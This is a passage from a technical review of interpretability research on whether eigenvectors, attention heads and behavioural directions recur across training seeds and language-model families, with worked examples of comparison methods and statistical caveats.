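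The input x is Ep, where p is the list of pixel values and E is an embedding matrix that each run learns from scratch, so two runs have unrelated coordinates for x. But qᵀEp = (Eᵀq)ᵀp, so every eigenvector q corresponds to a pixel pattern Eᵀq, and each pixel refers to the same image position in every run. Pearce and colleagues display their eigenvectors in this form. The agreement they report makes sense only in pixel coordinates, particularly because they also compare models of different widths, whose original eigenvectors have different numbers of entries. The pixel patterns for one digit need not be perpendicular, so one pattern may have a high cosine similarity with several patterns from another run.

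The range of 0.8 to 0.9 applies only to the top eigenvector. Pearce and colleagues also describe the order of the leading eigenvectors as very consistent, but the rest probably agree much less between runs because their eigengaps are small. In the 512-dimensional models, all but a small fraction of the eigenvalues are close to zero. The corresponding eigenvectors could differ completely between runs with little effect on the classifier, because keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowers accuracy by about 0.01%.

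All the runs also used the same training recipe, which strongly affects the eigenvectors. When Pearce and colleagues trained without adding noise to the images, the top eigenvectors picked out stray pixels instead of strokes. Changing the seed does not change the recipe, so agreement between seeds does not show that a slightly different recipe would give the same vectors.

Directions in retrained language models can be compared through the vocabulary, much as directions in image models can be compared through pixels. Multiplying a direction by the embedding or unembedding matrix gives one score per token, and these scores are comparable across models with the same tokeniser. This works best near the input and output, where the weights connect most directly to tokens.

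### Behaviour and representations of retrained language models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds 45 training runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds for each of five model sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. A new seed changes both the initial weights and how the training text is divided into batches, so it changes more than a new seed does in the SAE studies.

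Average accuracy was similar across seeds, but individual answers varied more. At the end of training, agreement between seeds on multiple-choice questions was about 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If models spread their answers evenly over four options, this means that two models choose the same answer to about 63% of the questions.

Van der Wal and colleagues also trained probes to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the activations. The probes were about equally accurate in every seed. Each run had its own probes, so this shows that the models hold similar information but doesn't show whether they store it in similar directions. The paper measures angles between probe subspaces only for successive checkpoints of the same run, which share coordinates. The angle was still around 20 degrees at the end of training, so even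 a single run may not settle on one direction for each property.

In two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, training loss spiked and final accuracy was unusually low. The spread of the singular values of these runs' weights rose abnormally and later fell sharply. Singular vectors depend on the gaps between singular values, so a study of one of these runs could report quite different leading directions from a study of the other eight.

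### Attention heads in retrained models

Attention patterns are easier to compare than activations. For each token in a prompt, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the earlier ones. The resulting table has one row and one column per token, whatever coordinates the model uses internally. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 kinds of small transformer, with 50 seeds for each kind that had two to eight layers and five for each kind the size of GPT-2 small. They measured the similarity of two heads as the cosine between their attention tables, averaged over 100 prompts, and matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of each of the other runs.

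In an eight-layer model, the average best-match cosine was about 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. In deeper models generally, the middle layers were the least stable. When Bali and colleagues allowed matches from any layer, heads in the middle layers often had their best match in a neighbouring layer, so a head's location can change as well as its pattern.

A cosine of 0.70 between attention tables is weaker evidence than the same cosine between residual-stream directions, because attention weights are never negative and the first token can attend only to itself. For example, if one head spreads its attention evenly over all the available tokens and another always attends to the first token, their tables have a cosine of 0.68 on a five-token prompt and 0.30 on a 50-token prompt, even though the heads behave very differently. Bali and colleagues found that stability drops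 sharply as prompts get longer, and part of that drop probably comes from the fall in this baseline cosine.

Matching may also explain part of the dip in the middle layers. Heads within an early or late layer resemble one another, so nearly any of them would be a good match. Heads in the middle layers are the most distinct, so one that failed to reappear would have no close substitute. Subtracting each head's average similarity to unrelated heads in the other run would help separate the two effects.

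The residual stream appeared much more stable than the heads, but Bali and colleagues measured it with centred kernel alignment (CKA), so the two scores are not on the same scale. CKA compares how two models arrange the same prompts relative to one another, which makes it immune to rotation. In its common linear form, it depends directly on the eigenvectors' loadings:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ cᵢⱼ² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² × Σⱼ μⱼ²)

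Here λᵢ and μⱼ are the covariance eigenvalues of the two models, and cᵢⱼ is the correlation, over the prompts, between the loadings on the i-th eigenvector of one model and the j-th of the other. The terms with large eigenvalues dominate the sum. Suppose that in both models the first eigenvector accounts for 90% of the variance and the second for the other 10%. If the loadings on the first eigenvectors are perfectly correlated and those on the second are uncorrelated, CKA is still 0.99. A high score is therefore good evidence that the dominant components match, but almost no evidence about the rest.

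A head's number in one run can't be used to find a similar head in another, because swapping two heads in the same layer, along with their weights, leaves the model unchanged. A claim about "head 2 in layer 3" therefore applies to one set of weights, and anyone replicating it has to search for heads by what they do. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) searched this way for heads that help Pythia-14M tell apart the meanings of a word such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the main training run, two heads in layer 3 increasingly attended from the ambiguous word to the informative one as the model got better at the task, and disabling the selected heads impaired performance.

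Rivière and Trott report that they reproduced their analysis of how this ability develops across all of Pythia-14M's seeds. Even within the main run, the heads' attention pattern held up poorly when the informative word changed position or part of speech. A search on a new seed could therefore find heads that pass the original test but respond differently from the first ones to other sentences.

### What training leaves free to vary

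Training optimizes a language model for prediction and an SAE for reconstructing activations with few features. Neither objective determines details that don't affect the result, such as the orientation of the residual stream, the order of the heads or the exact directions within a crowded subspace. This explains why overall performance and subspaces tend to change less under retraining than individual directions and locations. Some directions do affect the result, which explains the exceptions. For example, the top eigenvectors of the image classifiers recur fairly well, and changing them would change the classification.

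Regularisation can make runs from different seeds more alike, because it favours some solutions over others that perform about equally well. Bali and colleagues found that switching from Adam to AdamW, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, made the attention heads of their deeper models clearly more stable across seeds, with almost no change in performance. The L1 penalty may have a similar effect in SAEs. In both cases, reproducibility depends on the training method as well as the structure of the data.

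An unstable component may still be important. In GPT-2, removing unstable SAE features damaged reconstruction and prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for their lower activity. But Bali and colleagues found signs that removing unstable attention heads in later layers harmed predictions more than removing stable ones, though the correlations were small and noisy. This is a reason not to discard a component just because another run lacks an obvious match.

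The PolyPythias runs could be used to test directly whether eigenvectors of activations recur across seeds. A researcher could give the same prompts to all ten models of one size, compute the leading eigenvectors in each, and correlate their loadings between runs, allowing for changes of rank and for mixing between eigenvectors with close eigenvalues. Repeating the comparison on the models' weights from before training, which the release includes, would show how much of the agreement comes from the prompts and the architecture alone.

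## How can eigenvectors be compared between model families, and do they agree?

Different model families don't share a coordinate system, and neither do separate training runs of one model. Families usually differ in width too. Qwen 2.5 7B has a width of 3,584, Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 and Microsoft's Phi-4 has 5,120, so the cosine between their eigenvectors is undefined. Gemma 2 9B has the same width as Qwen 2.5 7B, but a cosine between their eigenvectors would still be meaningless because their coordinates are unrelated. The layers don't correspond either, as Qwen has 28, Llama 32, Phi-4 40 and Gemma 42. The tokenisers also split the same sentence differently, so activations can't be paired token by token.

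A researcher can still compare the models using a shared set of prompts or concepts. For example, the researcher gives both models the same prompts, records one vector per prompt in each, and compares the arrangement of the vectors in the two models.

### Correlating loadings

The simplest method compares loadings. Let aᵢ be the loading of prompt i on an eigenvector of one model, and bᵢ its loading on an eigenvector of the other. With ā and b̄ as the mean loadings, their correlation is

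r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²)

The table gives made-up centred activations for four roles in a model of width two and a model of width three.

| Role | Model A | Loading in A | Model B | Loading in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultant | (3, 1) | 3 | (1, −2, 0.2) | −2 |
| Reviewer | (1, −1) | 1 | (−1, −2, 0.2) | −2 |
| Bard | (−1, −1) | −1 | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |
| Ghost | (−3, 1) | −3 | (0, 3, 0.6) | 3 |

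The leading eigenvector is (1, 0) in A and (0, 1, 0) in B. The products of the two models' loadings sum to −18, and the squared loadings sum to 20 in A and 18 in B, so r = −18/√360 = −0.95. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so the agreement is 0.95. In both models, the consultant and the reviewer are at one end and the bard and the ghost are at the other.

Four prompts are far too few, because unrelated Gaussian loadings would reach an absolute correlation of 0.95 about 5% of the time. With 275 independent prompts, about 95% of chance correlations would lie within 0.12 of zero. Similar roles such as "ghost" and "wraith" are not fully independent, so including them would widen that range. The chance level can be much higher in practice. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) compared factors computed from models' behaviour, using a similar formula that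 does not subtract the means. The 95th percentile for random data was 0.58.

The correlation ignores how much variance each eigenvector explains. If a study pairs eigenvectors by rank, it also misses any that have swapped places.

### Projecting onto anchor prompts

*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) describes each direction by its cosines with the centered activations of a fixed set of prompts, called anchors. Let Â be a matrix in which each row is one anchor's activation minus the mean over all anchors, scaled to length one. For a unit direction v, the list of cosines is Âv, which has one entry per anchor whatever the model's width. If B̂ and u are the corresponding matrix and direction in another model, the agreement between v and u is the cosine between Âv and B̂u. This is close to correlating loadings, except that the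 anchors are separate from the prompts that defined the direction.

The method ignores any part of v that is perpendicular to every anchor. Kim and Han's 300 anchors span at most 300 dimensions, so at width 4,096 a random direction would lose about 93% of its squared length. The method also gives more weight to directions along which the anchors vary a lot, which can make different directions look alike. For example, (0.3, 0.95, 0) and (0.3, 0, 0.95) have a cosine of 0.09. If the anchors' variance is 25 times as large along the first axis as along each of the other two, the cosine between their two lists is 0.71.

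### Linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment compares all the components at once. If X and Y hold the two models' centred activations, with one row per prompt, then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F × ‖YᵀY‖_F)

This equals the earlier formula in terms of eigenvalues and loadings, so the largest components dominate it, and it never pairs individual eigenvectors.

With few prompts, CKA is also biased upwards. Two matrices of independent random numbers with 300 rows and 4,096 columns have a CKA of about 0.93. Real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions, which reduces the bias, but a raw score still needs a baseline. Debiased versions average zero for unrelated data. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected similarity scores for the effect of width and for the inflation that comes from picking the best-matching layers. Most of the global convergence that earlier studies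 reported between models could be an artefact, but agreement about which items are near neighbours remained significant after these corrections.

### Fitting a rotation

The remaining method finds a rotation that maps one model's vectors onto the other's. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, use the standard solution, orthogonal Procrustes. With the first model's vectors as the rows of X and their counterparts in the second as the rows of Y, it takes the SVD YᵀX = UΣVᵀ and sets R = UVᵀ. This R brings the first model's vectors as close as possible to their counterparts without stretching them (reflections are allowed). If the widths differ, R rotates only a subspace whose dimension is at most the smaller width. An eigenvector v of the first model becomes Rv, which has a meaningful cosine with an eigenvector of the second. The method ignores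 stretching, so it understates the agreement between two models that use the same directions at different strengths.

A good fit proves little by itself, because a rotation at width 4,096 has about 8.4 million free parameters. Suppose a researcher fits a rotation to 300 prompts whose vectors are perpendicular and equally long in both models. Some rotation will map each vector exactly onto its partner, and another will fit just as exactly if the researcher shuffles the pairs and matches "ghost" with "consultant". The rotation therefore has to work on prompts that weren't used to fit it. Repeating the procedure with shuffled pairs shows how much of the score comes from the rotation's flexibility alone.

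Murphy and Brostow used a similarity score that is 1 for an exact rotation. On the words used for fitting, it was 0.77 for the true pairs and still 0.40 for shuffled ones. On held-out words, the rotation fitted to shuffled pairs had no predictive value. They kept words with a common stem, such as "walk" and "walking", on the same side of the split, since having near-duplicates on both sides would make the held-out test too easy.

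### The Assistant Axis in three families

Lu and colleagues correlated loadings on principal components between Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles with the help of Claude Sonnet 4. Each model gave 1,200 responses per role by answering 240 questions under five system prompts. A language model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all. For each role, the researchers averaged the middle-layer activations separately for full and partial role-play, and dropped any average based on fewer than ten responses. They then ran PCA on each model's remaining 377 to 463 vectors and defined a vector's loading on a component as the cosine between the two.

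They then repeated the study with 240 character traits, such as "calm" and "flippant". Each trait's vector was the difference between responses that showed the trait and responses that suppressed it. The table gives the correlations between components of the same rank.

| Component | Roles: Qwen and Llama | Roles: Gemma with the other two | Traits: Qwen and Llama | Traits: Gemma with the other two |
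|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | above 0.92 | above 0.92 | above 0.81 | 0.93 with Qwen, above 0.81 with Llama |
| Second | 0.89 | below 0.61 | 0.86 | above 0.70 |
| Third | 0.56 | close to 0 | 0.91 | above 0.72 |

The first role component runs from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles that resemble an AI assistant, such as reviewers and consultants. The default assistant's activation supports this interpretation. When each component is scaled so that its two most extreme roles sit at 0 and 1, this activation lies 0.03 from one end of the first component and at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine.

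In Qwen and Llama, the second component seems to contrast collective characters, such as a swarm or a hive, with individual ones, while in Gemma it seems to contrast informal roles with systematic ones. The researchers put question marks after their labels for the third component.

Close eigenvalues could explain some of this disagreement. If Qwen and Llama had the same second and third components but mixed them differently, by an angle θ, both correlations would equal cos θ. They are 0.89 and 0.56, so mixing between those two components cannot be the whole explanation. For Gemma, the limits in the table don't rule out a swap in rank. Correlating every component of one model with every component of the other would show whether components were mixed or swapped.

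The families may also agree on the first component partly because of the text they read. Each model read its own responses, and a model playing a bard probably writes flowery prose whatever its family. Lu and colleagues also compared two versions of Gemma, giving the base model, which has had no training as an assistant, the responses that the instruction-tuned model had written. The two versions largely share coordinates, so their components can be compared by cosine, and the top three had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. The researchers suggest that the components come from pre-training, but both versions read the same text, which could also explain the similarity. Giving all three families the same set of responses would at least rule out differences in writing as a cause of their disagreement.

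Lu and colleagues recommend that anyone repeating the work on another model use a contrast vector instead of the first component. This vector is the mean activation of the default assistant minus the mean of all the fully role-playing vectors. It measures the difference between the assistant and the roles by definition, while the first component is not guaranteed to be an assistant axis in every model. In the three models, the contrast vector had a cosine above 0.71 with the first component at the middle layer and above 0.60 at every layer. At a cosine of 0.71 the angle between the two directions is about 45 degrees, so a study should state which one it used.

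### Behavioural directions in five families

Kim and Han compared Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and Gemma 2 9B, using 300 prompts from 15 benchmarks as anchors. Their directions cover ten behaviours and are differences between means over 100 pairs of prompts, not eigenvectors. The table gives average cosines for six of the ten behaviours.

| Direction | Among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi | Between Gemma and those four |
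|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Emotion (anger against joy) | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Factual questions | 0.83 | −0.12 |
| Sentiment | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Science | 0.57 | −0.08 |
| All ten | 0.79 | 0.19 |

Kim and Han describe Gemma's factual and science directions as pointing the opposite way from those of the other four families. The individual cosines are between −0.03 and −0.14, or angles of 92 to 98 degrees, so "unrelated" would be more accurate than "reversed". The other four families don't always agree with each other either, since Llama and Phi have a cosine of only 0.34 for gender bias.

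Two design choices raise the scores. The researchers picked each model's layer to maximise the cosines between families, although they report similar values over a broad range of middle layers. Some of the contrasts also differ in format as well as behaviour. For example, the maths direction separates school word problems from non-maths questions in a different benchmark, so the models could agree because they all represent that difference in style. Format explains less of the agreement on refusal, sentiment and emotion, because both sides of each contrast come from a single dataset. The four families still agree well on all three.

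A steering test gives better evidence that the shared directions affect model behavior. Kim and Han averaged the other four models' anchor lists for refusal into one list, c, then converted it into a direction for Mistral, Âᵀc, using only Mistral's activations on the anchors. Going from strong negative to strong positive steering along this direction raised Mistral's refusal rate by 43 and 46 percentage points on two benchmarks not used to find the direction. Mistral's own refusal direction raised it by 44 and 55 points, and a random direction by 7 and 2.

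Gemma's low scores may partly reflect the method. If a few very large coordinates dominate Gemma's activations on the anchors, they will also dominate every list of cosines. Standardising each coordinate before the projection would be an easy way to test this. Gemma still shares some structure with the other models. A classifier trained only on Gemma's anchor coordinates identified which of the ten behaviours a prompt given to Mistral belonged to with 47% accuracy. Chance is 10%, and classifiers trained on Llama, Qwen or Phi reached 78% to 80%.

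### Where syntax lies in eight models

Researchers can also compare models without matching directions, by testing whether the same statement about eigenvectors holds in each model. Acharya and colleagues did this for syntax in eight models. They computed the eigenvectors of each model's uncentred unembedding covariance, took the 10% with the largest eigenvalues and the 10% with the smallest, and projected final-layer activations onto each set. They then trained classifiers to identify each word's part of speech from the projections.

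| Model | Accuracy, high-variance subspace | Accuracy, low-variance subspace | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62.8% | 57.6% | +5.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.4% | 50.6% | +4.8 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 56.0% | 53.6% | +2.4 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 57.2% | 55.5% | +1.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.4% | 60.7% | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 62.5% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.2% | 58.6% | −1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 55.7% | 57.6% | −1.9 |

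The signs of the differences stayed the same when the researchers took 5% or 20% of the eigenvectors instead of 10%. But the differences are small, and classifiers that used the full activations reached 78% to 86%, so neither subspace is *the* syntax subspace in any model. The two Qwen generations also differ from each other, so the developer's name does not reliably predict the result. On Chinese text, the low-variance subspace did better in both Qwen models tested, by 5.1 points in Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.3 in Qwen 3 4B. If Qwen 3 had been tested only in English, it would have appeared to agree with Llama and Gemma without qualification.

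### Jacobian directions up to a rotation

Murphy and Brostow studied directions defined by their effect on the output. For a word with unembedding vector u, the direction is Jᵀu, where J is the Jacobian lens's average matrix from a given layer to the output. This direction raises the model's tendency to produce the word more strongly than any other direction at that layer. They computed these directions for 1,456 words in 23 language models from the Pythia, Qwen 3, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families.

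For pairs of models from different families, debiased CKA rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers. It was 0.002 when the researchers shuffled the words. Much of this agreement doesn't depend on what the layers have learned. The unembedding vectors alone scored 0.64, and models with trained unembeddings but random layers scored 0.57. Gemma 3 again scored somewhat lower than the rest, at 0.66 to 0.71.

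Murphy and Brostow then fitted rotations between 17 of the models on 6,000 words and tested them on 300 others. Steering a model towards "dog" should also raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". They steered models with their own directions and with directions rotated from another family, then compared these side effects. The rank correlation between the two sets of side effects was 0.78 at middle depth and 0.72 in late layers. With the best unrestricted linear map instead of a rotation, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.78.

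These are word directions, not eigenvectors, but if one model's centred word directions were an exact rotation of another's, their covariance matrices would have the same eigenvalues, and the rotation R would map each eigenvector to its counterpart. The match is only approximate. Allowing for each model's own variance along each axis raised the correlations to 0.84 and 0.77, so differences in scale explain most of the gap between the rotation and the best linear map. They do not explain why even the linear map's correlations are below 1. Differences in scale can also change the order of eigenvectors. If two models share the same pair of directions, with variances of 2 and 1 in one model and 1 and 2 in the other, the leading eigenvector of the first matches the second eigenvector of the other.

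### Leading and later components

Lu and colleagues' results on roles suggest that leading components agree between families and later ones diverge. This is to be expected, since the first component often has the largest eigengap. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) applied PCA to 171 emotion vectors in a Gemma model. The first component separated pleasant from unpleasant emotions and explained 26.7% of the variance, against about 27% in the original study. The next two explained 13.4% and 11.6%. In the original study, arousal, the contrast between calm and excited emotions, was a mixture of the second and third components that depended on the layer. If the 171 emotions were a random sample, the earlier rule for sampling error would give a typical rotation of 6 degrees between the first and second components, but 28 degrees between the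 second and third.

The choice of layer may add to the disagreement between families. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) measured how consistently each component orders personas across the layers of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The average rank correlation was 0.85 for the first component and 0.70 for the second and third. Two families compared at poorly matched layers would therefore tend to disagree more on the second and third components than on the first.

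But the trait results from the same three models don't fit the pattern. Qwen and Llama agree better on the third trait component (0.91) than on the second (0.86), and Gemma's correlations with both models are all at least 0.70. Whether later components diverge seems to depend on what the researcher varies in the prompts.

Model families can also agree on a leading component because of a prompt artifact. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) ran PCA on the activation differences for six properties, including risk and effort. The first component explained 68% of the variance in Llama 4 and 96% in Qwen3-235B. The paper attributes this component to a signal that the prompt has been modified, which all six contrasts share.

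Studies of behaviour also give mixed results. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) ran PCA on questionnaire answers from many models and found that two components reproduced between halves of the model set, but the third did not. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, all three factors matched across three models at 0.92 or above, but two of those models were the base and post-trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B.

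Of the activation studies described here, only that of Lu and colleagues correlates eigenvector loadings between families rank by rank. It covers only three models, so one unusual model can make two of the three correlations low, as Gemma did for roles. Gemma also differed from the other models in the anchor projection and, slightly, in the Jacobian comparison, but in the syntax study the exception was Qwen 2.5. Other fields have nevertheless begun to use the findings. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) draws on research into persona space when discussing which entity in a language model, if any, could count as a mind.

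Comparing more families would help, and so would measuring how reliable the loadings are within each model. Suppose that, in both Qwen and Llama, the third component's loadings correlated at only 0.70 between two halves of the roles' responses. Loadings from all the responses are more reliable than those from half of them, and the Spearman–Brown formula puts their reliability at 2 × 0.70/1.70 = 0.82. Dividing the correlation of 0.56 between the families by 0.82 gives 0.68, so sampling error would account for about 0.12 of the 0.44 gap between the correlation and 1. If the halves correlated at 0.99, sampling error would account for almost none of the gap.

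## What does replication in several families of similar size establish?

When a study finds a similar leading eigenvector in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, readers may take it for a fact about language models in general. The argument has four steps:

1. The families are separate cases.
2. The measurement is the same in each family and responds to the model, not to something the researchers supplied.
3. The result holds in every family tested.
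4. So the result holds in language models generally.

The last step is weak even if the first three are sound, because success in a few families can't establish a high replication rate. Three successes in three families drawn at random are compatible with a true rate as low as 37% at the usual 95% confidence level, since 0.37³ ≈ 0.05.

The draws are not random either. Researchers choose models that are popular, openly licensed and small enough for their GPUs, so the 37% applies at best to models of that kind. Some also choose models by their results. Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated part of an Anthropic study that found directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hong first tried a reduced version on several open models, then picked Llama 3.1 8B for the full version because it passed the most tests, 7 of 11 against 6 for Qwen 3 8B. Hong discloses this selection,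 but it weakens the evidence. If six models each had only a 30% chance of passing, at least one would pass 88% of the time.

### Are the families separate cases?

Models with different names can be closely related. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B by fine-tuning a Qwen 2.5 model on text that its R1 model wrote. Bell's gradient study included it alongside Qwen3-14B and Mistral-7B, so the study's three models arguably represent only two families. If the two Qwen models were certain to give the same result, three successes would count as two, and the lower limit would fall from 37% to 22%.

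Models with unrelated weights may not be independent either, because developers train on much of the same web text and adopt each other's designs. For example, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B all use grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share one set of keys and values. Agreement among these four is not evidence that a result holds in models without grouped-query attention.

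How often models make the same mistakes gives some idea of how independent the models are. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. On the larger leaderboard, a shared developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and a shared base architecture by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more, even across developers and architectures.

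Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 did so 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them. Researchers who want unrelated models can't always find out which ones are related.

The comparison with random choices exaggerates the dependence, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If two unrelated models each chose among three wrong options with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, they would agree 54% of the time. The near-identical pairs are better evidence of dependence, since differences in plausibility alone could hardly produce 97% agreement.

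A similar problem affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, and suggests shared web text as one cause. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), so every model's error contains the same outcome. If half the outcomes were "yes" and two models' forecasts were unrelated noise around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.80.

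A few models can also produce a pattern that seems to come from many. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) used the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix between questions to test whether there were groups of questions that each of 24 models tended to get all right or all wrong. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for particular answer letters, and it depended on one model, Llama 3.2 1B. Ali then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every rotation of the options. The remaining excess over chance was marginal, and Ali traced it to the same model and two pairs of near-duplicates.

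All three studies measure models' answers, not their eigenvectors, so we can't tell from them how many independent cases a set of families provides. But they do give us reason not to assume that three families provide three independent cases.

### One protocol, one set of errors

Using the same protocol for every model family makes the results comparable, but any artefact of the protocol will also appear in every family. Ali found no detectable structure within a single model when the model answered each question independently, but structure appeared when all the questions in one pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples.

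An artefact of this kind affected every model in a study by Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*. They fine-tuned nine models from seven families in the same way and tested eight properties against pass marks registered in advance. One test counted the eigenvectors of the gradient covariance needed to hold 90% of the variance, with a limit of 32. The count was between 21 and 24 for all nine models, but each covariance came from only 32 gradients, which span at most 31 dimensions after centring, so no model could have failed. With 256 gradients, the median over seven of the models was 169. Bell's sample of 200 prefixes per model caused a similar problem.

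A method can also be unreliable for the same concepts in several families. *From Stories to Features* (2026) computed vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts under several prompt formats and measured how much each vector depended on the format. The ranking of concepts by this dependence was much the same in three model families, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Of the roughly 52 concepts in the most format-dependent 5% for each model, 25 were the same in all three, whereas chance would give fewer than one. These 25 include verbosity, calibration and whether the model mentions its own training. A researcher who tested such a concept in three families with one format could easily get three matching vectors that all depend on that format.

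A study has to vary both the model and the text to separate their effects. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, did this with Apertus-8B and Gemma 4 E4B. Each model wrote a set of stories about 171 emotions, and each was then run on both sets. The researchers ran PCA on the resulting emotion vectors and correlated the components with human ratings of valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how excited the person feels). The table gives the highest correlation at any layer.

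| Model | Stories by | First component and valence | Second component and arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Apertus | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The valence result holds in all four rows. The arousal result depends on which model wrote the stories and hardly at all on which model processed them. In both families, the second component tracks arousal moderately well on Gemma's stories but barely on Apertus's, so a test with only one set of stories would have given matching results in the two families without revealing that the result depends on the stories.

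Procedural details also cause results to differ. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) splits the disagreement between emotion-vector studies into parts due to the extraction method, the settings within a method, and numerical precision. The relative size of each part varies by model. Treating one pooled agreement score as a measure of the effect of precision overstated that effect in Mistral and understated it in Llama 3.1. Two studies of different model families may therefore disagree for reasons unrelated to the families.

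### What counts as the same result?

Whether a result "holds" in another family depends on what has to match. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five respects in which a mechanism can generalise:

- Function: components in both models do the same job.
- Position: they sit at the same layer, or at the same relative depth.
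- Development: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Relation: they interact with other components in the same way.
- Configuration: they correspond to a similar geometric arrangement in the weights or activations.

Trott studied attention heads that attend to the previous token, in nine training seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In every size, such heads emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps. Their location was less consistent, and in the smallest model they formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. The training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of one size and 0.95 between sizes, but any two curves that rise once and level off are strongly correlated. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to the model's predictions.

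Correlating an eigenvector's loadings between families tests configuration. It tests position only if the researcher chooses the relative depth in advance, and function only if the researcher also steers with the vector or removes it. Testing development and relation requires separate experiments.

Valence has a similar configuration in the two models that van der Ben and colleagues studied, but it appears at different depths. In Apertus, the first component was unrelated to valence through the first half of the network, and their correlation passed 0.60 at layer 21 of 32. In Gemma, on Apertus's stories, the correlation peaked about 38% of the way through, dropped to near zero soon afterwards and recovered only to about 0.2. Anthropic's original study used a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude. At that depth, on the same stories, valence would have been clear in Apertus and at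 best faint in Gemma. Gemma's layers remain similar overall, with a CKA of at least 0.73 between any two, so valence may only have moved to a lower component.

Most developers release neither extra seeds nor training checkpoints, so one objection to Trott's programme is that generalisation is too hard to study. Trott accepts the difficulty and adds that existing models are not a representative sample of possible ones, but replies that this doesn't make the question less important. Pythia and OLMo 2 already allow some tests, and a study of position needs no checkpoints. The reply is reasonable, but Pythia's extra seeds are available only for models of up to 410 million parameters. For a 7-billion-parameter model, comparing families is often the only option, and it changes the seed, data, tokeniser and design at once.

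### Replications of findings from closed models

Outside replication matters most for closed models, because nobody outside the company can repeat the original calculation. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* considers three readings of the finding that Claude models have some awareness of their own internal states. The finding could apply to large post-trained models in general, only to models from Anthropic's training pipeline, or only to the most advanced Claude models. The failure on Llama is evidence against the first reading but does not distinguish between the other two.

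Emotion vectors partly replicated. In Hong's full version, Llama 3.1 8B passed 10 of 11 tests according to the results table, or 9 according to the abstract. As in Claude, activation along the emotion vectors predicted which activities the model preferred. For "hostile", the correlation was −0.71 in Llama and −0.74 in Claude. But steering had opposite effects in the two models. In Claude, adding an emotion associated with preference raised the model's preference for the steered activities, with a correlation of 0.85 across 35 emotions. In Llama, the correlation was −0.96, and steering changed ratings by only about −5 to +1 points, compared with −300 to +200 in Claude.

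Hong counted the −0.96 as a pass because that test used the absolute value. Ignoring the sign makes sense for an eigenvector, whose sign is arbitrary, but an emotion vector has a fixed sign because it is the mean activation for one emotion minus the overall mean. The reversal is therefore a real difference in function. Hong suggests that positive emotions make Llama suppress unsafe activities so strongly that the average falls.

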